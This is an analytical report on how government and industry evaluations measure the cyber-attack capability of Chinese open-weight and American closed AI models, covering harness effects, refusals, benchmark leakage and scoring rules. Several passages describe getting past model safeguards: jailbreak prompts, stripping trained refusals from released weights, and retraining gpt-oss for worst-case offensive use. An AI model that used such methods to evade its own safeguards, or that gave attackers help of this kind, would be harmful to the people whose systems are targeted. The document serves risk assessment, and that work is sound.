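None of the three companies ran both an American and a Chinese model in both kinds of harness, which makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from their results. In Hacktron's test, GLM-5.2 in the company's harness beat GPT-5.5 in Codex by 11 points, but GPT-5.5 led by 29 points when both used Hacktron's harness. Of the two American models, GPT-5.5 gained 40 points from that harness and Opus 4.8 gained three, so neither can be treated as representative of American models in general.

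Graphistry, the other firm whose tests drew attention to GLM-5.2 in June, also makes its own harness, Louie.ai. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 security-investigation tasks, while Claude Opus in Louie.ai solved 35, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). Because the harness may have differed as well as the model, the comparison can't show how much either contributed. In eWeek's view, the Semgrep and Graphistry results support a claim about assisted security analysis, not about developing exploits or carrying out whole attacks.

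### Whether Chinese models gain more

If an open-weight model and a closed model gain equally from a better harness or a larger token budget, the gap between them stays the same. A standard harness therefore makes the gap look larger than it is only if the open-weight model would gain more from a better harness than the closed model would.

Few studies have measured this difference, and only one, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), concerns hacking skills. In it, Galea Curmi and Wilde searched for vulnerabilities in a real codebase whose flaws were not public at the time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, compared their own harness with five others on programming and general computer tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on long AI research tasks in different harnesses. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the largest differences between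 harnesses on a programming test.

| Study | What changed | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Minimal to detailed instructions (security flaws found) | GLM-5.1: +41 | GPT-5.5: +6.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, *EvoX* | Average of five harnesses to EvoX (percentage points) | GLM-5.3: +10.7; Kimi K3: +7.9; DeepSeek V4 Flash: −0.6 | GPT-6 Astra: +0.5; Opus 5: +0.4; Sonnet 5: −1.3 |
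| *Beyond Final Scores* | Claude Code to OpenCode (average score) | Kimi K2.7 Code: +0.046 | GPT-5.5: +0.014 |
| Epoch AI | Largest difference between harnesses | Kimi K2 Thinking: up to 15% | GPT-5: up to 11% |

In most of these comparisons, the Chinese model was more sensitive to the harness. But the size of the effect varies greatly, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained nothing from EvoX. The company behind EvoX also has an interest in showing that it helps. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Kimi gained about three times as much as GPT-5.5 from switching from Claude Code to another harness, but the models' ranking did not change. Epoch AI's figures show how much scores can change with the harness, but they don't show which harness suits which model.

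The vulnerability study deserves the most weight. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice with minimal instructions and twice with detailed ones, which listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms. With the detailed instructions, GLM-5.1's average rose from 30.5 confirmed security flaws to 71.5, and GPT-5.5's rose from 80 to 86.5. GLM-5.1 therefore found 38% as many flaws as GPT-5.5 with minimal instructions and 83% as many with detailed ones.

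Much of this gain probably came from extra work. The cost of a GLM-5.1 run rose from about $13 to $71, while the cost of a GPT-5.5 run rose only from $100 to $108. The share of GLM-5.1's reports that were false or unresolved also rose from 13% to 28%, or from five to roughly 28 reports per run. A skilled attacker could sort through them, but the detailed instructions did not show GLM-5.1 to be as careful as GPT-5.5.

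Galea Curmi and Wilde also gave models the detailed instructions together with a map of how the program's parts connect. With both, GLM-5.1 found only 42 flaws, far fewer than with the instructions alone. An evaluator who added the map to get the most out of GLM-5.1 would have underrated it.

A comparison can be unfair even when every model runs in the same harness. The table shows the percentage of 63 difficult command-line tasks that each of three models completed in tests by Li and colleagues.

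| Harness | GLM-5.3 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 41.3 | 57.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 42.9 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| PI | 31.7 | 30.2 | 60.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

GLM-5.3 was 16 points behind Opus 5 in OpenHands but eight points ahead of it in DeepSeek Harness. Its gap to GPT-6 Astra ranged from eight points in OpenHands to 29 in PI. An able attacker would choose a harness that suits the model, so it is more relevant to compare each model's best score. On that basis GLM-5.3 trails GPT-6 Astra by about 17 points, a gap that testing both models in PI would overstate and testing both in OpenHands would understate. Each configuration had only one counted run per task, so differences of a few points may be chance.

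Where Chinese models do gain more, they may do so because they are weaker rather than because they are unfamiliar. When Galea Curmi and Wilde moved from minimal instructions to the version with the program map, Google's small Gemma model nearly doubled its findings, GLM-5.1 found 38% more, and GPT-5.5 gained nothing. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports the same pattern within one Chinese family. On a programming test, OpenCode's advantage over a minimal harness fell from about six percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. PentesterLab (2026) similarly describes a security company that is removing parts of its harness because newer models can do more of the reasoning themselves.

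If the error comes mainly from the models' weakness, it should shrink as Chinese models improve. But Kimi K3's trouble with file edits shows that a capable model can still have a problem with a particular harness, which an evaluator would notice only by reading the records of failed attempts.

These studies suggest that standard agent software underrates some Chinese models, mainly at finding vulnerabilities. The effect is uneven, and the studies don't justify adding a fixed number of points to official scores. None of them measured unequal gains in exploit development or in attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were furthest behind. A large error specific to CAISI's harness seems unlikely for GLM-5.2, because Irregular also placed the model near Opus 4.6. A weakness common to both harnesses could still have lowered its score.

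### Combining models

DeepSeek V4 Pro solved some of Lebovic's ten scenarios that GLM-5.1 did not. When he took the better of the two models' results in each scenario, the combined score matched that of Claude Opus 4.7. This method required no coordination between the models and no special harness.

The pair could use up to 50 million tokens per scenario, twice Opus's limit of 25 million. Lebovic considers this fair because attackers are usually limited by cost. A full run cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7, about 36 times as much.

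But the pair had two attempts, and a second attempt helps even with the same model. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found over two runs, so adding a second run increased the total by roughly 10% to 47%. To measure the benefit of pairing GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Lebovic would have to compare the pair with two runs of GLM-5.1. He would also have to pair American models with each other before concluding that combining models narrows the gap between the two countries' best tools.

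There is better evidence that models find different flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested 24 combinations of model and harness, which together found 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive combination, GLM-5.3 in a minimal harness, found 160 of them (about 60%) over two runs. Only one combination found each of 38 flaws (about 14%), some of which may be among those 160. These differences can come from the harness as well as the model, but even the highest individual score leaves out much of what a group of models can find.

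Combining models also adds their mistakes together. In that study, more than a quarter of the security reports from both GLM-5.1 and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro were false or unresolved. An attacker can easily tell which of two break-in attempts worked, as Lebovic's method assumes, but has to check each possible flaw in a pooled list.

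## The released model and the model an attacker could make of it

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can give the model a better harness or a larger token budget, but can also change the weights themselves, by removing the refusals that the developer trained into the model or by training it further on hacking. CAISI and AISI mostly test Chinese models in the form their developers released, so their scores could understate the capability of a model that an attacker has modified. Refusals seem to have lowered these models' scores only a little on the tasks that evaluators set. Further training is the larger unknown, because its effect in the known cases has ranged from almost no gain to more than doubling the score.

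### Which safeguards stay on

For the capability tests in its July 2026 report, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, so that filters would not lower the scores. GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards because CAISI ran it on its own servers. CAISI tested no model without its model-level safeguards. In separate tests of the safeguards, it used the public versions of the American models.

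| Situation | Closed American models | Open-weight Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's capability tests, July 2026 | System-level off, model-level on | No system-level, model-level on |
| CAISI's safeguard tests, July 2026 | Both on | No system-level, model-level on |
| AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Safeguards disabled | As released, through a hosted service |
| An attacker without special access | Both on | Neither, if the attacker removes the refusals |

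CAISI's setup measures the capability of open-weight and closed models on equal terms, because only trained refusals can interfere with either. It reflects an attacker's situation less well, because only the developer of a closed model can remove its trained refusals, and most customers can't get the model without filters either. In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported that Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

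Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights can alter its refusals without Z.ai's permission, and the altered model might do better than the released one. Filters make the American models less useful to a criminal without special access than their scores suggest. For such a person, the gap between the American models and GLM-5.2 is therefore probably smaller than the one CAISI measured.

### When a refusal lowers a score

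Suppose that a model refuses a share r of the tasks in a test and succeeds at a share a of those it attempts. If the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest, then

score = (1 − r) × a

A model that could solve 40% of the tasks but refuses a quarter of them scores 30%. If r is zero, the refusals have not lowered the score.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on the wording. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, choosing the most effective of 30 public ones for each model. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it had up to 300 turns to build an exploit. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.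 Most capability tests use requests that aren't openly malicious, since defenders also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. Suppose that GLM-5.2 did refuse a quarter of the full set and earned nothing on those tasks. Its ExploitBench score without refusals would then be

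21.4 / 0.75 ≈ 28.5

That is still well below Opus 4.8's 38.1, so refusals can't explain the gap between the two models on this test. SaferAI's comparison supports this, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given.

Refusals could matter more in tests that require a model to deceive people, as some of Irregular's scenarios do, or that describe the target as a victim. Evaluators could easily show whether they do by publishing the number of refusals next to each score.

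Counting refusals would miss answers that comply but give little help. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail GLM-5.2 gave in reply to malicious requests, and found that the best jailbreak tended to reduce it. A jailbroken model's answers are therefore a poor guide to what it could do if someone changed its weights to remove the refusals. CAISI tried only prompt-based attacks, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

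### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to measure the effect of altering the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that developers had been judging the risks of open-weight models from the released version alone. They trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, and then tested the result.

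The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

For the cyber part, OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests. It also trained a version on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, mostly at high-school and college level, with access to a command line and a web browser. For the final test, it used a held-back set of professional-level tasks and five small cyber ranges. It compared the results only with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model.

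The training raised the score on professional tasks only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the cyber tests. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless OpenAI gave it hints. Other ways of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks at least once. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

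The biology results help explain why. Most of the improvement there came from removing refusals and using the browser better. In the cyber tests, the original gpt-oss had never refused, so removing refusals could not help, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking: it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, and practice on puzzles did not fix those problems.

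The study provides less evidence about Chinese models than its list of comparisons suggests. It tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking only on biology and only as released. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in those tests, although several of the differences were small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other open-weight models' worst-case capabilities by not retraining them as well.

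A determined attacker might also have gained more than OpenAI did, because the training tasks contained no real undiscovered flaws and the harness was basic. Scores of zero on the ranges could hide progress, for the same reason as on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, since the study contributed to its decision to release the model, but it published the evidence for these objections.

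The main government tests of Chinese models in 2026 did not repeat OpenAI's retraining exercise. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 as released, and AISI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, when they could hardly have retrained it. Money is one obvious obstacle, because a test on OpenAI's scale could cost a seven-figure sum per model, and in the summer of 2026 a new Chinese contender appeared about once a month. The evaluator would also have to protect the resulting dangerous model from theft.

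### How much a fixed base can gain

Results from Chinese developers suggest that the gpt-oss study is a poor guide to how much further training can add. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. Z.ai adds that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation.

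The German article *GLM-5.3* gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores as 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and 日本時事新聞 reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that performance in exploit development had more than doubled. The 30-point gain in Z.ai's scores is nearly twice the 16.7-point gap that CAISI had measured between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 fairly measured the model that people could download in June, but it did not indicate that the same base could do so much better by August.

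(A shared base also implies that the two models are about the same size. That is hard to reconcile with the 320 billion parameters that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives for GLM-5.3, since Irregular counts about 750 billion for GLM-5.2. One of the figures is probably wrong, and the comparison of the two is then no evidence that smaller models can be better at hacking.)

Kimi K3 is a second example. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on the joint British and American test. The headline was right about K3 at the time, but K3.1 Pro, the post-trained successor to K3, solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 33.3% for K3.

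These two models gained a lot while gpt-oss gained almost nothing, perhaps partly because the two Chinese companies trained for far more than hacking puzzles. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as much better at complex coding and long tasks, and Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields. Such training could fix the general faults that held gpt-oss back, such as poor use of tools and giving up early. GLM-5.2 had similar trouble in Irregular's tests, where it could start an attack but not sustain one.

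Broad training is also much harder for an attacker to copy than training on puzzles. It takes a lot of computing power, many tasks that a computer can mark, and people who have done it before. Z.ai had a stock market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, so what it can do in two months is a poor guide to what a criminal group could do. A government with its own AI programme might come closer. The gain from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests how much room for improvement was left in the base model, but the gpt-oss study suggests that a moderately funded attacker may not be able to use much of it.

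Most attackers would also have had little reason to try improving GLM-5.2 in June, since they could wait until the end of August and download a better version.

### Z.ai's delayed release

In a statement carried by traeai, Z.ai cited "clear dual-use risks" when it held back GLM-5.3's weights from 14 to 28 August. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

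Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor the model's work and train it to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen add that the company planned to restrict the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

Of these measures, only the trained refusals stay with the weights, and they don't seem strong. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

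The delay may still have been useful, because it gave Z.ai's vetted security partners two weeks to look for problems, and defenders could use what they found. But the public had no official assessment when the weights came out. CAISI published one 20 days later, on 17 September, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

When evaluators test a model through the developer's service before its weights are public, the service may apply filters that the released weights lack. If those filters block some of the tasks, the early score will be lower than the score of the model that attackers later download. Evaluators should therefore treat the early score as provisional and rerun at least part of the test on the released weights.

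### Moonshot's removal of training data

With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead cut hacking-related training data to limit what the model learned. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the curbs, and Constantin compares the released model's scores with those of a version trained with that data included. The scores come from Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

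| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cut | 90.5% |

The cut doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took back only a small part of what post-training had added since K3:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own figures it succeeded. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that it would have beaten without the cut. Outsiders can't check these figures because they all come from one unpublished test that Moonshot designed and ran.

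Missing knowledge is harder for an attacker to overcome than refusals. Removing a model's refusals gives the attacker access to whatever it can already do, but teaching it a skill it never learned requires finding suitable material and training the model on it. Moonshot's unfiltered version scored 90.5%, so K3.1 Pro's base can reach that level with the right material. The released model scored 9.5 points lower, which is a rough estimate of how much a very well-equipped attacker could raise its score on this test. Public estimates of this part of the elicitation error are rare. The 9.5 points are not an upper limit, because Moonshot was not trying to make the unfiltered model as good at hacking as possible.

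Moonshot also made the cut late, in post-training, so it could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Even cutting material from a model's main training data can have less effect than expected. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology material in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. More reassuringly, they also concluded that an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing material back. Hacking may differ in this respect, since much of it is ordinary programming that no developer would want to remove.

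### AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges, although Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model when AISI published the result in December 2026. Faisal reports that both models worked in the same harness, with a standard set of security tools and no internet access. AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as released, through a hosted service. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, twice the limit for ranges in July.

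| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, starting inside the network | 3 of 10 attempts completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced, starting outside with no login details | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

The results don't show that K3.1 Pro is the better model. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. AISI says it can't rule out modest differences. The average number of steps is better evidence that the two were close, because it draws on every attempt.

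A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker would pay around $140 for each completed attack on a network like Doing Life, which has nobody watching for intruders.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to jailbreak or modify it. In the formula above, r was zero, so model-level safeguards did not lower its score through refusals. The lack of refusals also makes it unlikely that filters on the hosted service interfered. AISI did not try further training, which could still produce a more capable version.

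The test can't show that Moonshot's data removal failed. AISI had no results for the unfiltered version, and it did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot had used to measure the effect of the removal. Both Doing Life ranges contain a planted route to the target, so a model can finish them by finding the weaknesses along the way and keeping track of a long attack. Those abilities overlap with ordinary system administration and programming, and Moonshot had spent three months improving K3.1 Pro at such work.

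## Signs that scores overstate these models

Leaked test material and generous scoring rules can make a model look stronger than it is. The clearest gap between public and private scores comes from programming tests, not hacking tests. Cyber tests also show direct evidence of memorisation, including by American models. However, independent testers have largely confirmed Z.ai's main exploit score for GLM-5.3.

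### How test material gets into a model

Developers train models on text from the web, and many public tests use material that was already there. SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, uses bugs that were reported on GitHub and later fixed, so the corrected code is public. The software flaws used in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025, according to the IT company noze's article *GLM-5.3*. The newest had therefore been public for nearly 14 months when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A developer can delete copies of a test from its training data but may miss a blog post that explains the same flaw in other words.

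A score can also overstate a model's general skill even if the test hasn't leaked. During post-training, a model attempts many tasks that a computer can mark, and the training reinforces whatever worked. Axios reported that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Such practice teaches real skills, and it inflates a score only if the model also learns habits that help on the test and nowhere else, such as recognising the kinds of crash that the grader accepts. Developers can also pick the version of a model that does best on a well-known benchmark, which favours versions that scored well by chance.

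Pogorelec reported that Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, which is the most direct evidence of leakage in a cyber test. A model that remembers the original program can look for what changed in the altered one. This does not help against a real target, where the flaw is in the original program.

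GLM-5.3 might still have succeeded in some of the runs behind the 80% figure without the remembered code. The code gave it an early clue in some runs, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too. Memorisation can therefore inflate their scores as well, and nobody has published figures that show whether it helps Chinese models more.

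ExploitBench has a related weakness, in that a model can earn credit without exploiting the intended flaw. Depending on the model, 36.4% to 83.1% of captured flags came from the intended flaw, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The test uses old versions of V8, so a model might recall a published exploit for some other flaw. Japan's AI Safety Institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its exploits during the test or drawn on training material, 日本時事新聞 reported.

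### Public and private programming scores

CAISI ran five models on SWE-Bench Verified and on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language. Each score is the percentage of test cases the model passed.

The best models score close to the maximum on SWE-Bench Verified, so differences in percentage points can mislead. The last two columns therefore compare odds, meaning the share of test cases passed divided by the share failed. A value of 2 means a model's odds were twice GLM-5.2's.

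| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, public test | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 1 | 1 |

Mythos Preview led GLM-5.2 by 14 points on the public test and 38 on the private one. Measured by odds, Mythos Preview's lead doubled, and GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 grew even more. An inflated public score for GLM-5.2 would produce this pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, so the problem may not be specific to Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer.

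But Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 did not change. If the drop between the two tests is a sign of inflation, Opus 4.8's public score was about as inflated as GLM-5.2's. PortBench may instead require a skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have and the other three models lack. The figures support scepticism about Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 is roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but they are weaker evidence of a problem specific to Chinese models than the 38-point gap suggests.

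This evidence applies only partly to hacking. Writing an exploit also takes sustained programming, so a model that struggles on PortBench might struggle with a long exploit. But PortBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw or break into a network. Both cyber capability tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are public, so the report had no private test of those skills.

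AISI's comparison includes private tasks, which makes it the best available substitute for a direct test of score inflation. AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks, as CAISI did on its public tests. If leaked puzzles had greatly inflated GLM-5.2's public scores relative to Claude's, AISI should have found it well below Opus 4.6. On cyber ranges, AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with the slightly older Opus 4.5. This could reflect a little inflation, but it is also consistent with the model's trouble sustaining long attacks.

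The strongest case of a gap in cyber testing is an older Alibaba model, Qwen 3.5, which scored well on public benchmarks but "vastly underperformed" on the private break-in scenarios that Lebovic used. Its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the same scenarios. Even a small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 on some of them. Writing in April 2026, Lebovic concludes that the common complaint that Chinese models look good only on selected benchmarks was true until a few months earlier but no longer consistently holds.

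GLM-5.3 improved on outside programming tests as well as on Z.ai's own benchmarks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it placed second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, while GLM-5.2 placed fifth. Z.ai's own results suggest that older benchmarks slightly overstate the model's ability. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2%, within a point of the best American model. On the newer and much harder version 3.0, it scored 28.3%, while the best score Z.ai listed was 34.6%.

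### Z.ai's scores and scoring rules

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, nobody had independently verified its cyber scores, as Baptista and Chen noted. Two government institutes have since repeated ExploitBench. The percentages below are converted from the institutes' scores out of 16.

| Tester | How the tester scored GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Capabilities pooled over three revisions | 54.4% | 24.4% |
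| CAISI | Best of three attempts | About 61% | 21.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | One attempt | 52.1% | 21.0% |

Extra attempts raise a score, and the scoring rule determines by how much. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of capturing each of a task's 16 flags, independently, every time it tries. Its average score is 30%. The best of three attempts would score around 40%. If the tester pools the attempts and counts every flag captured at least once, the expected score is

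1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A steadier model that captures the same eight flags every time scores 50% under all three rules. That is higher than the erratic model's average score but lower than its pooled score. Real flags are not independent, since a model usually needs the easier ones to reach the harder ones, so the effect on ExploitBench should be smaller than in this example.

Whether pooling overstates the threat depends on the attacker. Someone with a private copy of a browser can try three times and keep the best exploit, so the best of three reasonably measures what that person could achieve. A pooled score is harder to justify because it can combine capabilities from three exploits even if no single exploit has them all.

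Two other evaluations support GLM-5.3's score despite this objection. The Japanese institute gave the model one attempt per task and still got within about two points of Z.ai's figure. CAISI got a higher figure than Z.ai did, so Z.ai may have understated what its model can do.

The comparison with other models is less secure. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes how the company ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench but not where the 78.0% for Anthropic's strongest model came from. If that score is an average over single attempts, the real gap is wider than the published 23.6 points. Z.ai probably copied its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 24.4% and 32.2%, from the joint British and American results, which are identical to the decimal. If so, its claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score would rest on results from two different setups. The Japanese test still supports the claim,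 because both models ran under the same revised conditions and the score rose by about 150%.

GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is harder to check. Z.ai ran each task once, removed the projects' Git records and restricted internet access, all of which make cheating less likely. But it set no time limit, and it did not state in its notes which of CyberGym's four difficulty levels it used. The levels differ in how much the model is told about the flaw. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 3.45% of tasks at the level with the least information and 17.12% at the level with the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Four days after Z.ai's announcement, GLM-5.3 was not on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and Z.ai itself had submitted the entries for its earlier models.

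The 84.5% is still plausible, because Tencent, using its own harness, reported 84.0% for GLM-5.1, well above Z.ai's figure for that model. But the inference that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models is doubtful. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

A time limit can favour models with faster hosting, as it did on a third benchmark, ExploitGym. Z.ai adjusted the time each model spent to reflect typical hosting speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 up to 288,000. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in that time and Kimi K3 solved 36. With six hours, Kimi K3 could write about as much as GLM-5.3 could in two, and it solved 70. Speed matters to an attacker in a hurry, but much of GLM-5.3's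 nearly threefold lead at two hours comes from faster hosting rather than greater capability.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American officials accuse several Chinese developers of doing this with American models. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

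If the allegation is true, it could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at exploit development. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits. The Decoder suggests that K3 could have matched Western models on common tasks without acquiring their deeper exploit skills. Its programming scores would then overstate its hacking ability.

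K3's scores fit that explanation fairly well. In Z.ai's table, it beat Opus 4.8 by 67.5% to 58.0% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and by 80.0% to 78.1% on CyberGym. Its lead at programming did not carry over to exploits. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2% in the joint British and American test, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% in CAISI's, though these results come from separate assessments.

The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had given K3 little practice at exploit development, with or without distillation. Western models also fail at the last stages. Opus 4.7 never escaped V8's sandbox in Lee and Brumley's test, and Opus 4.8 reached the highest stage on only one of 41 tasks in the Japanese test. K3's failure to achieve code execution is therefore weak evidence about where its training data came from.

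A distilled model can also surpass its teacher. A developer can ask the teacher to attempt a task many times and train the student only on the successes, so that the student learns to do reliably what the teacher does occasionally. The developer can then train the student further, without a teacher, on tasks that a computer marks.

There is some evidence that models can outperform those they were allegedly distilled from. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, which critics say Z.ai used to distill it, on Lebovic's private scenarios, where copied benchmark skill would be little help. But most of the targets were web applications and similar systems, and filters may block help with these less often than help with browser exploits. Lebovic also found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outperformed GLM-5.1.

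GLM-5.3 is better evidence on exploit development itself. In the Japanese test, it reached the highest stage on eight tasks, while Opus 4.8 did so on one and GLM-5.2 on none. Even if filtered training data held GLM-5.2 back, post-training removed that disadvantage within about two months.

### Telling an inflated public score from a low private one

If a model does well on public tests and badly on private ones, its public score may be inflated, or its private score may be too low because the tester set the model up badly. The gap looks the same in either case, but further tests can distinguish the two.

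| Check | Result if the public score is inflated | Result if the private score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the private test in the setup the developer recommends | Little change | Score rises |
| Rerun the public test in the private tester's setup | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Alter public tasks so that remembered answers no longer work | Score falls | Little change |
| Compare equally hard tasks from before and after the model's training | Worse on the newer tasks | Similar on both |
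| Read the records of the attempts | Answers appear with little investigation | Tool errors, lost reasoning or early stops |

The Japanese institute's test of GLM-5.3 shows why these checks matter. In its first run, the model scored 3.8% on ExploitBench, far below the 54.4% that Z.ai had published and below even GLM-5.2's 17.5%. The records showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks exploits, 日本時事新聞 reported. Without checking them, an evaluator could have accused Z.ai of exaggerating its score fourteenfold.

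The institute then changed three settings that controlled whether the harness requested the model's reasoning, kept it and sent it back in later turns. GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1%, and GLM-5.2's rose from 17.5% to 21.0%. Nearly all of the apparent exaggeration was an elicitation failure. The institute changed the settings together, so it could not tell which one mattered most. It gave Opus 4.8's score only for comparison and did not rerun that model with revised settings, so GLM-5.3's 20-point lead over it may be too large.

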